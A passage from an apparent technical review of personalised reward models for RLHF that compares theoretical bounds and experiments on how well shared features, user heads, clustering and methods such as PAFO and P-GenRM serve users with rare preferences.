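| Penalised fit | k·√(d/(nm)) + k/√m + √k·h + ε·k^1.5·√(d/m) |
| Spectral method | √(dk/(nm)) + √(k/m) + h + √(εk) |
| Lower limit for any method | √(dk/(nm)) + √(k/m) + h + εk/√m |

The lower bound has a term for each of the three sources of error and another for outliers. The √(dk/(nm)) term comes from learning the shared features, √(k/m) from learning the head, and h from divergence.

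The penalised fit learns all users' spaces and heads together and penalises each space's distance from a central one. The spectral method fits each user separately, shrinks unusually large weight vectors to limit the influence of outliers, and keeps the k strongest directions. It reaches the lower limit if there are no outliers and one further quantity stays bounded. Neither method reaches the limit when there are outliers, and Tian and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can.

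Suppose 1,000 users supply 500 examples each, with d = 50 and k = 3. Learning each user's preferences separately gives an error of about 0.32. With no outliers and h = 0, the spectral bound is 0.09, so sharing helps as long as h is below about 0.22. If 1% of users are outliers, the spectral bound rises to 0.27, while the penalised fit's bound is 0.18. Constants could change these comparisons, but the √(εk) term is a weakness of the spectral bound because it doesn't shrink as users supply more data.

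The h term doesn't shrink as a user supplies more comparisons either, but the error from learning alone does, so a user with enough data will eventually do better alone. This happens when √(d/m) falls below h, at about d/h² comparisons. For a user with a divergence of 0.8, that is about 80 comparisons if d = 50 and 6,400 if d = 4,096. If that user has supplied 225 comparisons to a system with 4,096 weights, he is probably better off with the shared features, even though they omit most of what he wants. Tian and colleagues multiply h by the length of the user's weight vector, so for the same angle, the loss is larger for users with stronger preferences.

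### A safeguard for users who don't fit

Both of Tian and colleagues' methods end with a step that limits how much sharing can harm anyone. The system refits each user's weights b on that user's own data, with a penalty of

(γ/√m) · ‖b − b_shared‖,

where b_shared is the result of the shared fit. If the user's data don't clearly contradict the shared fit, the weights stay there. If they do, the weights move away, and the penalty pulls them back with a force of at most γ/√m, however far they go. With γ of about √(d + log n), the result stays within roughly √((d + log n)/m) of what the user would have learned alone. That is about the error of learning alone, so sharing can increase the error by at most a constant factor. Yu and colleagues' squared penalty has no such limit, because its pull grows with distance and is strongest on the most atypical client.

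Suppose the blind user's own data would recover his weights exactly, the shared fit gives him (0.6, 0, 0), and the penalty can move his weights by at most 0.32. His weight on accessibility is then 0.48 instead of 0.8. The gap for the example pair is now 0.3 − 0.48 = −0.18, so the model ranks the pair correctly. With β = 0.1, a policy tuned for him would give the less accessible response 14% of the time, compared with 95% under the shared features.

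Tian and colleagues prove that the safeguard also covers outliers, provided that their data follow some linear model. The guarantee excludes users whose data are arbitrary, for example because an attacker has changed them. They also prove that if outliers may be present, no method can guarantee the worst-served user an error below a constant times √((d + log n)/m). The safeguard therefore gives atypical users nearly the best guarantee possible, though it is no better than the guarantee they would get by learning from their own data alone.

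This safeguard may be of little use for large reward models, because the proof requires each user to supply more than about d examples. With d = 4,096 weights and m = 225 comparisons, √(d/m) is 4.3, more than four times the length of the user's true weight vector. A model that assigned every response the same reward would have an error of only 1. Tian and colleagues note that the penalised fit can work with only about k + log n examples per user, but then it loses the safeguard. To keep it, a developer would first have to compress the 4,096 numbers into far fewer without discarding what atypical users care about.

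### Distance from a cluster

Park and colleagues use label discrepancy to measure how badly a cluster's reward might fit one of its members. They adapt the idea from research on learning from mismatched data. For a user i, a cluster c and a class of possible rewards r, it is

disc(i, c) = max over r of |Eᵢ[log P_r(choice)] − E_c[log P_r(choice)]|.

Each expectation is the average log-probability that reward r assigns to the choices in one dataset. The discrepancy is large if some reward fits the user's choices much better or much worse than it fits the cluster's.

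For a single pair, the difference inside the bars simplifies to (pᵢ − p_c)·g, where pᵢ is the chance that the user picks the first response, p_c is the chance that the cluster's members pick it, and g is the reward gap. If the user picks the first response 10% of the time, the cluster's members pick it 90% of the time, and the class allows gaps of up to 3, the discrepancy is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

Label discrepancy can be small even when a user's preferences differ from the cluster's, because the maximum covers only rewards that the shared representation can express. Suppose the blind user joins a cluster whose members all have weights (0.6, 0, 0). If differences between responses are normally distributed and heads have norm at most 1, his label discrepancy is only about 0.014, compared with about 0.28 for a user who dislikes long responses as much as the cluster likes them. His low discrepancy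 makes him look like a good match, but the cluster's reward still misranks about 30% of pairs for him. Park and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the representation fits every user.

Their guarantee for clustering is also an average. With plenty of data, it bounds users' average loss by a constant times the square root of their average discrepancy. If 99 users match their clusters perfectly and one has a discrepancy of 2.4, the average is only 0.024. Adding clusters can reduce the discrepancy, but the system must then learn more rewards from the same data. The part of the bound that depends on the number of clusters falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per user, so halving it takes about 16 times as many comparisons. Park and colleagues' bound for a model with a separate head for each user falls with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many.

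### Results for preferences and results for other data

Park and colleagues are the only ones among these researchers who prove their results specifically for preference comparisons.

| Result | Data or loss | Who the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' threshold | Smooth, strongly convex losses | The average client, or every client within R |
| Yu and colleagues' penalty | Smooth, strongly convex losses | Every client within R |
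| Scaman and colleagues' weighting | Smooth, strongly convex losses | One target client |
| Tian and colleagues' similar representations | Linear regression, with extensions to logistic and some non-linear regression | Every user who isn't an outlier, and a weaker guarantee for outliers with linear rewards |
| Park and colleagues' clustering | Preference comparisons | The average user |

With a linear reward on fixed features, a Bradley–Terry comparison is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. Tian and colleagues' extension, like the threshold theorem, therefore applies to such comparisons if its other conditions hold. One of those conditions is that the loss curves enough around each user's true weights. The bounds weaken as this curvature falls, which is a problem for users with strong preferences because the loss is nearly flat for choices that are almost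 certain.

Tian and colleagues bound the error in a user's weights, and the federated results bound that error or the loss on new examples. Park and colleagues bound the loss in reward from the policy itself, which is what the user experiences, but their bound holds only when divergence is zero. Extending their result to the blind user would require showing how an omitted feature affects the responses that a tuned policy is likely to produce. The effect could be worse for those responses than for an average pair, because tuning raises the probability of responses that score high on the features the model has, including long answers full of tables.

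## What can be guaranteed to every user rather than to the average user?

A mean loss of 0.005 over 100 users adds up to a total of 0.5, and one user could bear all of it. Losses against a user's own optimum can't be negative, so the worst-served of n users loses at most n times the mean. The mean also limits how many users can do badly: at most five of the 100 can lose 0.1 or more. A developer relying on the mean alone would have to reduce it to 0.00005 to guarantee that none of the 100 loses more than 0.005. Estimation error usually falls with the square root of the amount of data, so that would take about 10,000 times as many comparisons. A bound that applies directly to each user would require far fewer comparisons.

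### A bound for each user

Park and colleagues prove such a bound for systems that give every user a head of their own. Their algorithm fits the shared features and all the heads to everybody's comparisons, then chooses each user's policy with the cautious max-min step described earlier. Suppose n users supply m comparisons each and the representation has k features. With probability at least 1 − δ, every user i has a loss of at most

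Cᵢ · √(c · [k · log 𝒩 / (nm) + (k + log(n/δ)) / m]).

This version omits a small regularisation term and some constants that depend on the Bradley–Terry curve. 𝒩 is roughly the number of distinct reward models the system has to choose between, so log 𝒩 measures how much it has to learn. The first term in the brackets is the error from learning what users share, and all nm comparisons help reduce it. The second is the error from learning one user's head, and it shrinks only as that user makes more comparisons.

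Making the bound hold for all n users at once adds little to it. Park and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a single new user when the system fits that user's head on frozen features, with log(1/δ) in place of log(n/δ). With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 3 for one new user and about 17 for a million users.

The multiplier Cᵢ can differ greatly between users. It compares the learned reward's errors on the responses that a good policy for user i would give with its errors on the responses that labellers compared. If the good policy always gives a response that makes up a quarter of the sampled responses, Cᵢ is at most 2. If that response makes up only 1% of them, as a plain-text answer might for the blind user in the earlier examples, the limit rises to 10. The theorem covers both users, but his bound could be five times as large as a typical user's, and he would need about 25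 times as many comparisons to offset that.

### The two terms in numbers

With linear features on an embedding of d numbers, log 𝒩 is about dk + nk, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The shared term therefore has two parts, k²d/(nm) and k²/m, and only the first shrinks as more users join. The table uses d = 4,096, k = 8 and m = 225 from the Community Alignment example, with δ = 0.05.

| Users | Shared term, part that shrinks with n | Shared term, part that doesn't | Personal term | Square root of the total |
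|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.83 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 2.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

With 200 users, almost all of the bound comes from learning the features, so recruiting more users helps everyone. Beyond 10,000 users, recruiting more helps much less, and increasing the number to a million lowers the bound in the last column only from 0.70 to 0.63. Reducing it substantially from there requires more comparisons from each user.

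These figures show how the terms scale but don't estimate how much a real user would lose, because they omit constants that are very large when some users have strong preferences. The constants are large because the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat for large reward gaps. If reward gaps can be as large as 3, the constants multiply the personal term by about 490 and the shared term by about 240,000. They depend on the largest gap any user could have, so a few people with strong preferences weaken the bound for everybody.

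Park and colleagues prove a lower bound on a user's loss of a constant times Λ·√(k/m), where m is the number of comparisons from that user. The bound does not depend on n, the number of users. There is always some problem in which the user the developer wants to protect loses at least this much, however many other people take part. Any guarantee for each user must therefore depend on that user's own data. For k = 8, √(k/m) is 0.19 with 225 comparisons, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 800.

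For a very large population with linear features, the upper bound is about √(k²/m), which is √k times the lower bound, or 2.8 times when k = 8. Park and colleagues do not close this gap. It arises because log 𝒩 includes the weights of every user-specific head as part of the shared problem, and the proof multiplies the total by k.

The table also assumes that everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, though Park and colleagues say their results extend to unequal numbers. If the personal term then depends on each user's own count, in a population of 200 it is about 4 for someone who rated four pairs of recipes and 0.07 for someone who rated 225. The guarantee still covers the first user but is too weak to be useful.

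### What user diversity adds

User diversity is the assumption that lets Park and colleagues turn an average-case guarantee into a per-user one. In an appendix, they analyse a similar algorithm without it. Apart from constants, the mean loss over users is then at most

√(log 𝒩 / (nm)),

and any one user's loss is at most √(log 𝒩 / m), which is √n times as large. The factor comes from the same arithmetic as the opening example. The proof first bounds the mean squared error in users' reward gaps. To reach a single user, it replaces that user's squared error with the sum over all n users.

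With the numbers in the table's first row, the average bound is 0.87 and the individual bound is 12.4. Increasing the number of users to a million lowers the average bound to 0.19, the same order as the lower limit of √(k/m), but raises the individual bound to 189. A user who learned from only their own 225 comparisons would have a bound of about √(d/m), or 4.3. Without diversity, the theory therefore supports sharing for the average user but not for any particular user.

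Diverse preferences close the gap between guarantees for the average user and guarantees for every user, because errors in the learned features then raise the mean error. Suppose the system has learned the wrong feature for formality. If only one user in 1,000 cares about formality, the mean error stays small even though that user's rewards are badly wrong. If many users care about it, the mistake raises the mean error noticeably, so a small mean error is evidence that the feature is right. Once every feature is accurate, each user's own comparisons only have to determine k weights.

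Formally, the smallest squared singular value of the k-by-n matrix whose columns are the users' heads must be at least a constant times n/k. This is the earlier condition that s, the users' mean squared weight in the direction they care about least, must be at least a constant times 1/k. The heads have bounded length, so their mean squared weights in k perpendicular directions have a bounded total, and the condition means that no direction can have much less than an equal share of that total.

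### Which atypical users the assumption excludes

Disagreeing with the majority doesn't violate the assumption. Someone who dislikes long answers contributes as much squared weight to the length feature as someone who likes them just as strongly. If enough people care about length in either direction, the theorem's guarantee is as strong for a lone dissenter as for anyone else, and the dissenter's own policy can give short answers.

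The condition can fail for a user who is the only one to care about something. In the earlier example, it fails on the blind user's accessibility axis, and adding typical users makes the failure worse.

The theorem excludes the blind user whether the representation includes accessibility (k = 3) or leaves it out (k = 2). With k = 2, the other users' heads satisfy diversity, but the blind user's true reward no longer fits the features, which violates the theorem's assumption that no user has any divergence. The bound for new users has the same limitation, since a newcomer's reward must fit features learned from earlier users' data.

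For a fixed population, diversity is a matter of degree. With linear features, the factor k in the shared term becomes 1/s in the general case, because an error in the least-covered direction can be up to 1/s times the mean error. If j users have a weight of 0.8 on accessibility and nobody else cares, then s = 0.64·j/n and the shared term becomes

log 𝒩 / (0.64 · j · m).

The total number of users cancels out of the denominator. Only comparisons from the j users who care about accessibility help the system learn that feature, so recruiting ten more people who use screen readers would help the user more than recruiting a million who don't. If j is 1, his bound is the same, apart from a constant, as the one Park and colleagues prove without diversity.

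Diversity can also fail when users are too similar, and their data then provide little information about the features on which the few dissenters differ. Suppose every head consists of a common vector of length 1 plus a personal deviation of length 0.1, with the deviations spread evenly over eight directions. Then, in the directions the common vector doesn't cover, s is about 0.00125, a hundredth of 1/k. The Community Alignment experiment suggests this is a realistic worry, since deleting the personal parts of the fitted heads barely changed accuracy.

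### Clusters protect only the total

When users in a cluster share a reward, Park and colleagues bound only the sum of users' losses, so a single user could bear all of it. With 100 users, guaranteeing the worst-served user the bound that now applies to the average loss would require making the average bound 100 times smaller. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per user, so a developer would need 100⁴, or 100 million, times as many comparisons from each user.

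Even that would work only if every user matched their cluster. In the earlier example with one mismatched user among 100, the average label discrepancy of 0.024 adds its square root, 0.155, to the bound on the mean loss. Multiplying by the number of users gives a limit of 15.5 on the mismatched user's loss. If rewards lie between −1.5 and 1.5, nobody can lose more than 3, so this limit is uninformative, and collecting more comparisons won't lower it.

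The problem starts with the algorithm. Like the clustering step in MaxMin-RLHF, it fits all users' choices together and can fit one user poorly to fit the others better. A useful per-user theorem would use each user's own discrepancy instead of the average, so that a developer could at least identify the users whom clustering serves poorly.

### Regret that stops growing

Kang studies a system that keeps learning while people use it. In each round, a random user sends a prompt and picks the best of several responses. The system then refits the shared features and all the heads, and uses the new estimates to generate later responses. The system is greedy, meaning it never chooses responses just to learn more about a user.

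Kang measures failure by regret, which for one user and one prompt is the reward of the user's best response minus the reward of the response that the system currently ranks first. Kang averages regret over prompts and users, weighting users by how often they appear, and sums it over rounds. The main theorem is that under user diversity, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. When the system learns from stored comparisons instead, the number of comparisons needed to reduce expected regret to ε grows only as log(1/ε).

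Two conditions make such fast learning possible. The set of possible reward models must be compact, which for the usual models means bounded parameters and continuous features. Each user's best response must also beat the runner-up by at least a fixed margin on almost every prompt. Once the system's reward estimates are off by less than half that margin, it ranks the best response first and has no regret.

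Kang's version of diversity concerns only directions that can change someone's best response, and it also sets no minimum share of users for any of them. The condition holds if the heads span every direction. One blind user among 100 is enough to cover accessibility, so this theorem applies to him.

Kang describes diversity as both necessary and sufficient. According to a second theorem, if diversity fails, then for any learner in a broad class there is some true reward model under which total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof uses two reward models that make almost the same predictions but rank different responses first. A learner can't quickly tell which one is true, and it keeps making mistakes under at least one of them.

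But the background conditions already rule out such a pair. If two models in a compact set give nearly the same rewards, and each one's top response wins by a fixed margin, they must rank the same response first. In the appendix on stored data, Kang proves from these conditions alone that any model with positive regret predicts choices worse than the true model by at least a fixed amount. By another theorem in the paper, this property is equivalent to diversity, so diversity always holds under the stated conditions, and the logarithmic lower bound applies to no case that satisfies them.

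The positive result still holds however varied users' tastes are, but it depends on the fixed margin and the fixed, finite list of users. If a direction can change a user's best response, that user's preferences give it some weight, and the user's own choices will eventually reveal it. The proof does not cover a service that new people keep joining.

### How long a rare user waits

Averaging over users matters less here than in the opening example, because the average regret can reach exactly zero. Regret is never negative, so if the average is zero, every user's regret is zero. When the system learns from N stored comparisons, the probability that any regret remains is at most a constant times exp(−cN). With enough data, every user on the list almost certainly gets their best response on almost every prompt.

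The catch is the rate c, which Kang defines as

c = γ² / (128 · (log K + 2B)²).

K is the number of responses shown at a time, and B is the largest absolute value a reward can take. γ is the smallest amount, averaged over users, by which a wrong model's predictions can be worse than the true model's. If a wrong model makes mistakes about only one user, γ is multiplied by that user's share of the data.

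The blind user's example shows how severe this is. His true reward gap on that pair is −0.5, but the model without accessibility predicts +0.3, which raises the expected log-loss on the pair by about 0.078. If all his comparisons are like this one, with K = 2 and B = 1, and everyone shares his preferences, 1/c is about 150,000 comparisons. If he instead supplies only 1% of the data, γ is at most 0.00078 and 1/c is at least 1.5 billion comparisons, of which he would have to supply 15 million. The full bound also multiplies 1/c by a logarithmic factor.

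He wouldn't actually need that many. The bound on the total number of comparisons from all users grows with the inverse square of a user's share, so it requires more comparisons from a rare user than from a common one with identical preferences. This is probably a result of the proof method, which bounds the error of the pooled loss and needs that error to be small enough for his small contribution to be detectable. Once the features were accurate, analyzing his comparisons separately should give a total that grows only with the inverse of his share. Even then, a user who supplied 1% of the data would wait 100 times as long as someone who supplied all of it.

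Kang's main simulation doesn't test this case. It had ten users who appeared equally often, 100 prompts and 100 possible responses per user, and ten shared features. Over 400,000 rounds, the system ranked a wrong response first in roughly 1.5% to 1.9% of rounds, nearly all of them early. Total regret in three runs with different sampling settings was between about 37,800 and 41,400, with no more than 272 added in the second half of any run. The results agree with the theory, but each user made about 40,000 comparisons, while the median in Community Alignment is 225.

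The ten users also had nothing to gain from sharing. A 5-by-5 matrix of weights describes each user's reward completely, so ten separate models need 250 numbers, while ten shared matrices and ten heads need 350. The simulation shows that greedy learning can work, but not that one user's data helped another.

Another simulation used 100,000 stored comparisons with 10, 50 or 100 users, and sharing did reduce the number of weights in the two larger populations. Mean regret fell roughly exponentially with the amount of data in all three populations. Coverage of the weakest direction was more than 100 times better with 50 users than with 10, because Kang drew the users' heads at random. Adding typical users to a real population wouldn't improve coverage of a rare concern in this way. The results are also averages over users, so they don't show whether the remaining mistakes fell on one person.

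### Can a small group borrow everyone's data?

Mukherjee and colleagues claim a much stronger guarantee for SharedRep-RLHF, their method with shared features and one head per group. When each group has a separate reward model, as in MaxMin-RLHF, the error in group u's reward weights is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / N_u),

where N_u is the number of comparisons from that group. For SharedRep-RLHF, they state the same bound for every group with N, the size of the whole dataset, in place of N_u. They also measure the error over all the compared pairs, not just those that the group itself judged. A minority that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons would have a bound one-tenth as large, as though it had made all 10,000 itself.

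The claimed bound can't hold in general. Suppose the features are already perfect, and all that's unknown is whether a small group prefers tables or plain text. The group answers one question, and its rewards for the two formats differ by 1. Its members pick the format they like less 27% of the time, so no method can guarantee an error rate below 27% when identifying their preference. Comparisons from other groups don't help, because they contain no information about this group's head. Yet the claimed bound falls towards zero as other groups supply more data, and its failure probability δ could be set at 5%.

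The proof fails in the step from all groups to one. It correctly starts with a sum of squared prediction errors over the whole dataset, in which each group has its own error vector. The next step uses a single error vector for every comparison in the sum, and the bound for any individual group depends on this substitution. The substitution would be valid only if all groups had the same error vector.

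Without that step, the argument can support only a bound on the average

Σ_u (N_u / N) · e_u²,

where e_u is the error for group u on its own comparisons. A group with 1% of the data could have a squared error of 1 while contributing just 0.01 to this average. To get a guarantee for one group, a developer has to multiply the average bound by N/N_u. If the average shrinks as 1/N, the group's squared error then shrinks as 1/N_u, the same rate as in MaxMin-RLHF.

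Sharing could still help a minority, but a valid bound would need a separate term for learning the group's head. That term would be about √(K/N_u) for K shared features and N_u comparisons from the group, by analogy with the theorem of Park and colleagues. With K = 2, it is 0.14 for a minority that supplies 100 comparisons and 0.014 for a majority that supplies the other 9,900. Sharing would have an advantage over separate models because the group would need to learn only K weights instead of d, and K can be much smaller than d.

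The system would also need accurate features, and the minority faces the same problem as the blind user. If only the minority cares about a feature, only the minority's comparisons reveal it. In the mathematics experiment's setting of K = 16, two groups also can't satisfy the user diversity condition, because two heads cover at most two directions.

Two further results depend on the faulty bound. One is the theorem that SharedRep-RLHF estimates every group's reward better than MaxMin-RLHF once the dataset is large enough. The other is the number of comparisons said to be sufficient for a nearly optimal max-min policy. If a minority supplies 1% of the data, the total number of comparisons has to be 100 times the number needed from that minority. The experiments, in which sharing helped most when the minority was small, don't depend on the proof.

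The algorithm uses the bound, however, because it calculates its uncertainty penalty from N. Every group gets the same penalty under a given policy, whether it supplied 100 comparisons or 9,900. A penalty based on N_u would be about ten times as large for the 1% minority. It would make the policy favour responses that the minority's own choices support over those that only appear to suit its members.

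## Does a personalised reward model serve atypical users as well as others?

In most tests so far, personalised reward models have served atypical users less well than others. With simulated users, whose preferences researchers can make as rare as they like, the models predict common preferences better than rare ones. The evidence from real people is weaker because most of them have supplied too few comparisons to show who is badly served. Even a reward model that predicts everyone's choices well can produce policies that some users would find useless.

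### Two more ways to personalise a reward

User heads are one way to personalise a reward, and researchers often compare them with two others. In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, a neural network turns a few of a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers, z. The reward model then scores responses using both the text and z. A few comparisons leave doubt about what the user wants, so the network produces a probability distribution q(z) instead of a single value. Training maximises

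E[log P(user's choice | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

where p(z) is a fixed distribution that is the same for everyone. The first term favours accurate predictions. The second keeps q(z) close to p(z) unless the user's comparisons justify moving away. A new user only has to answer some questions, and the model needs no retraining.

Personalized RLHF (P-RLHF) instead learns a list of numbers for each user's ID and places it in front of the prompt. As Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, describe it, training maximises

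α · log P(choice | this user) + (1 − α) · log P(choice | generic user).

The generic user has the same numbers whoever made the choice, so this term learns what people have in common.

VPL did well in its first tests. In one, some simulated users preferred the more helpful of two answers and others preferred the more honest one. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the users agreed, so a reward model that treats everyone alike could hardly beat chance. It predicted 50% of the users' choices, while VPL predicted 75%. There were also only two types of user, so a few comparisons were enough to identify each user's type.

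### Rare preferences among simulated users

Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on populations in which some preferences are rare. They used two datasets:

- **Personal-LLM.** Ten existing reward models score eight responses to each prompt. Each of 100 simulated users has their own weighting of the ten scores, and prefers the response with the highest weighted score to the one with the lowest. Zhao and colleagues drew the weights so unevenly that nearly every user in effect follows one reward model. The minority is the 15 users whose choices the others agree with least.
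- **DSP.** Each prompt has answers in five styles, and each of 500 simulated users always prefers one style. Academic answers suit 60% of users and business-like answers 25%. The other three styles suit 5% each, and their users form the minority.

The table shows the percentage of test choices that each model predicted correctly. GPO (group preference optimisation), another personalised method, predicts a user's choices from their earlier comparisons.

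| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

VPL and GPO gave minority users little or no benefit, and on Personal-LLM both served these users worse than the plain model did. P-RLHF helped them a great deal, but still left a gap between minority and other users of 19 percentage points on Personal-LLM and 9 on DSP.

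The plain model's 31% on DSP is close to the 25% expected from a model that ignores the user and ranks the styles by popularity. Each comparison pairs a minority user's favourite style with one of the other four at random. Such a model would always rank the favourite below the two popular styles and, on average, would rank it above the other two rare styles half the time. VPL and GPO score little better, so they apparently learned almost nothing about what distinguishes these users.

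Fewer or noisier comparisons from minority users can't explain this gap, because every simulated user supplied 20 training comparisons and chose by a fixed rule. Zhao and colleagues' other explanation is that common preferences dominate a training loss summed over everyone's data. P-RLHF learns a separate set of numbers for each user, but the language model that uses them is shared, and most of its updates come from majority users' data.

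Most of P-RLHF's accuracy gap between the majority and the minority on Personal-LLM came from its training, not from the minority's preferences being harder to predict. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model further on the minority's comparisons alone, its accuracy for that group rose to 87% on Personal-LLM and 83% on DSP. However, its accuracy for the majority fell sharply, to 74% on Personal-LLM and 49% on DSP.

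### Training specialists, then combining them

Zhao and colleagues' own method, Pareto Fairness Optimization (PAFO), tries to keep the benefits of specialised training without that cost. It aims for a Pareto improvement across groups and works as follows:

1. Train a P-RLHF model, which also receives examples of the user's past choices, on everyone's comparisons. This model serves as the majority's specialist.
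2. Make a copy for each minority group and train it further on that group's comparisons.
3. For every training comparison, record the reward gap that the specialist for that user's group predicts.
4. Start the final model from a minority specialist and train it on everyone's comparisons, using a mixture of the ordinary loss and a second loss that penalises differences from the specialists' predictions.

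For example, if a specialist predicts a reward gap of 2, the second loss trains the final model to give the higher-reward option a probability of 88%. Training one model to imitate others in this way is called distillation. The final model needs no group labels when people use it.

In one example, a user who likes literary answers asked about job hunting. P-RLHF gave the poetic answer a reward 3.8 lower than a drier one, which implies a 2% chance that the user would prefer the poetic answer. PAFO gave the poetic answer a reward 0.66 higher, which implies a 66% chance.

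PAFO was more accurate than P-RLHF for both groups on both datasets. Compared with the plain model, it reduced the majority's accuracy on DSP from 78.76% to 78.72%, so the claim that nobody loses doesn't strictly hold there, though the difference is three or four comparisons out of about 8,500 and could easily be chance. The claim also concerns group averages, so individual users in either group could have lost accuracy.

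Simple reweighting, which multiplies the minority's losses by a number slightly above 1, is a strong alternative to PAFO on Personal-LLM. It also improved accuracy for both groups compared with P-RLHF, and PAFO made only five more correct predictions out of 300 for the minority. PAFO has a clearer advantage on DSP, where reweighting helped the minority but lowered the majority's accuracy by two percentage points. However, Zhao and colleagues tried only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and chose among them by the majority's accuracy. Even a weight of 1.3 raises a 15% minority's share of the total weight only to about 19%. A larger weight might have helped the minority more, but it would probably also have hurt the majority more.

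PAFO also improved on P-RLHF by only about a third as much as the minority specialists did. A system that sent each user to the right specialist would have scored 87% for the minority and 89% for the majority on Personal-LLM. Zhao and colleagues want a single model because developers usually don't know a new user's group. But all the simulated users in this test had supplied training data, so the system could have stored their groups along with their IDs. PAFO's advantage would be with new users, whom this test didn't include.

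The theory behind PAFO doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement either. Zhao and colleagues compare PAFO's training updates with a direction that would improve the model for every group at once. They prove that the cosine of the angle between the two is at least

(μ − ν) / (1 + ν).

Here μ is the cosine that PAFO would achieve without a certain error term, and ν is the relative size of that term. The bound is positive only when ν is smaller than μ, and the theorem doesn't establish that it is. Even an update that points roughly in the right direction can harm one group. The proof also assumes that each specialist is at least as confident as the final model about every correct choice in its group, which may not be true.

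Some bias towards common preferences remains. On Personal-LLM, a user whose support rate was ten percentage points higher still got about four points more accuracy under PAFO, compared with five under P-RLHF and eight under the plain model. Both datasets are also easier than the hardest real cases, because every preference in them is shared by several users, so neither includes anyone like the blind user who alone cares about accessibility.

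### When each user supplies thousands of comparisons

A separate reward model for each user protects unusual preferences well if there is enough data. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets, two with simulated users and one, Reddit TL;DR, with real annotators. One of the simulated datasets, their version of Personal-LLM, had eight users and tens of thousands of comparisons per user. A majority vote among the eight users matched one user's choices only 33% of the time. A separate model captured this user's preferences, P-RLHF captured them only partly, and the plain reward model failed to capture them.

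On average, though, P-RLHF was the most accurate method on all three datasets, beating separate models by up to 6%. The method that was best on average was therefore not the best for the most unusual user. The earlier comparison between FedAvg and local training showed the same pattern.

The benefit of personalising also depends on how much people disagree. When users had strongly opposed preferences, the methods differed in accuracy by up to 36%. On TL;DR, where each of the five annotators agreed with the majority vote at least 81% of the time, nearly all the methods performed about equally.

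New users rarely have thousands of comparisons. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new simulated user, GPO came close to the accuracy of a separate model trained on that user's full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the plain model. But GPO was only 34% accurate for Zhao and colleagues' minority users. The two tests differ in many ways, including the amount of data, but they suggest that a method can adapt well to new users on average and still fail those with rare preferences.

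Personalising can also damage abilities that every user needs. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by up to 20%. Scores fell for the two sets of simulated users but stayed roughly stable for the TL;DR annotators. They call this loss a "personalization tax" and warn that it matters most for users who differ greatly from the majority. They retrained a whole model for each user, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small user head on frozen features would cause the same damage. A head could still learn to reward unsafe answers if the user preferred them.

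### What the data from real people show

Real users' comparisons give a less dramatic picture, partly because personalising hardly improves accuracy at all. Three teams tested personalised reward models on PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of language models' answers:

- Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, found that a plain reward model predicted 64.4% of choices and VPL 64.3%. Their own method reached 65.3%.
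- Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, reported 63.3% for a plain model and 58.3% for VPL when both used an 8-billion-parameter language model. Their own method reached 65.3%.
- Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found that a plain model with 64.5% accuracy beat every personalised model they tried. The best of those reached 62.7%.

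Zhang and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a personalised model can treat common and rare preferences equally. Their model, P-GenRM, reads a user's past choices, writes a description of what the user wants in the current situation, and turns that description into weighted criteria for scoring answers. The researchers grouped these descriptions into clusters of 18 to 930 comparisons. Average accuracy was 65.2% when every cluster counted equally and 65.3% when every comparison did, so the model was about as accurate on small clusters as on large ones.

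Accuracy in individual clusters ranged from 58% to 75%, but chance could account for much of that spread. A cluster of median size has 105 comparisons, which gives a standard error of nearly five percentage points, and accuracy varied across clusters with a standard deviation of four points. The test may still miss badly served users because the clusters group descriptions that the model wrote. A person whose preferences it described wrongly could end up in the wrong cluster.

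P-GenRM can borrow criteria from similar users, which helps as a supplement to the user's own criteria but is a poor substitute for them. On PRISM, it correctly predicted 65.3% of choices using one set of criteria based on the user's own history, and 57.7% using only the criteria of eight similar users. Averaging 16 sets of the user's own criteria with those of eight similar users raised accuracy to 68.1%, but with 16 similar users it fell to 64.6%. Borrowing presumably helps least when nobody else is very similar to the user.

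Cai and colleagues examined the worst-served users. Their method gives each user a head on two shared features and learns a starting point from which heads adapt quickly. It also puts extra weight on users with high losses during training. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users was still only 38%, below chance.

Much of this apparent unfairness could be noise. PRISM users supplied about 22 comparisons each in Rezk and colleagues' version of the data, and Cai and colleagues kept half of each user's data for testing. If each user had 11 test comparisons and a model were 65% accurate for everyone, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would still average about 40% by chance. Cai and colleagues' results for Reddit annotators are more convincing because each annotator judged nearly 1,900 test pairs. Existing methods also did much worse for the hardest tenth of these annotators, although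 that is only four of 40 people.

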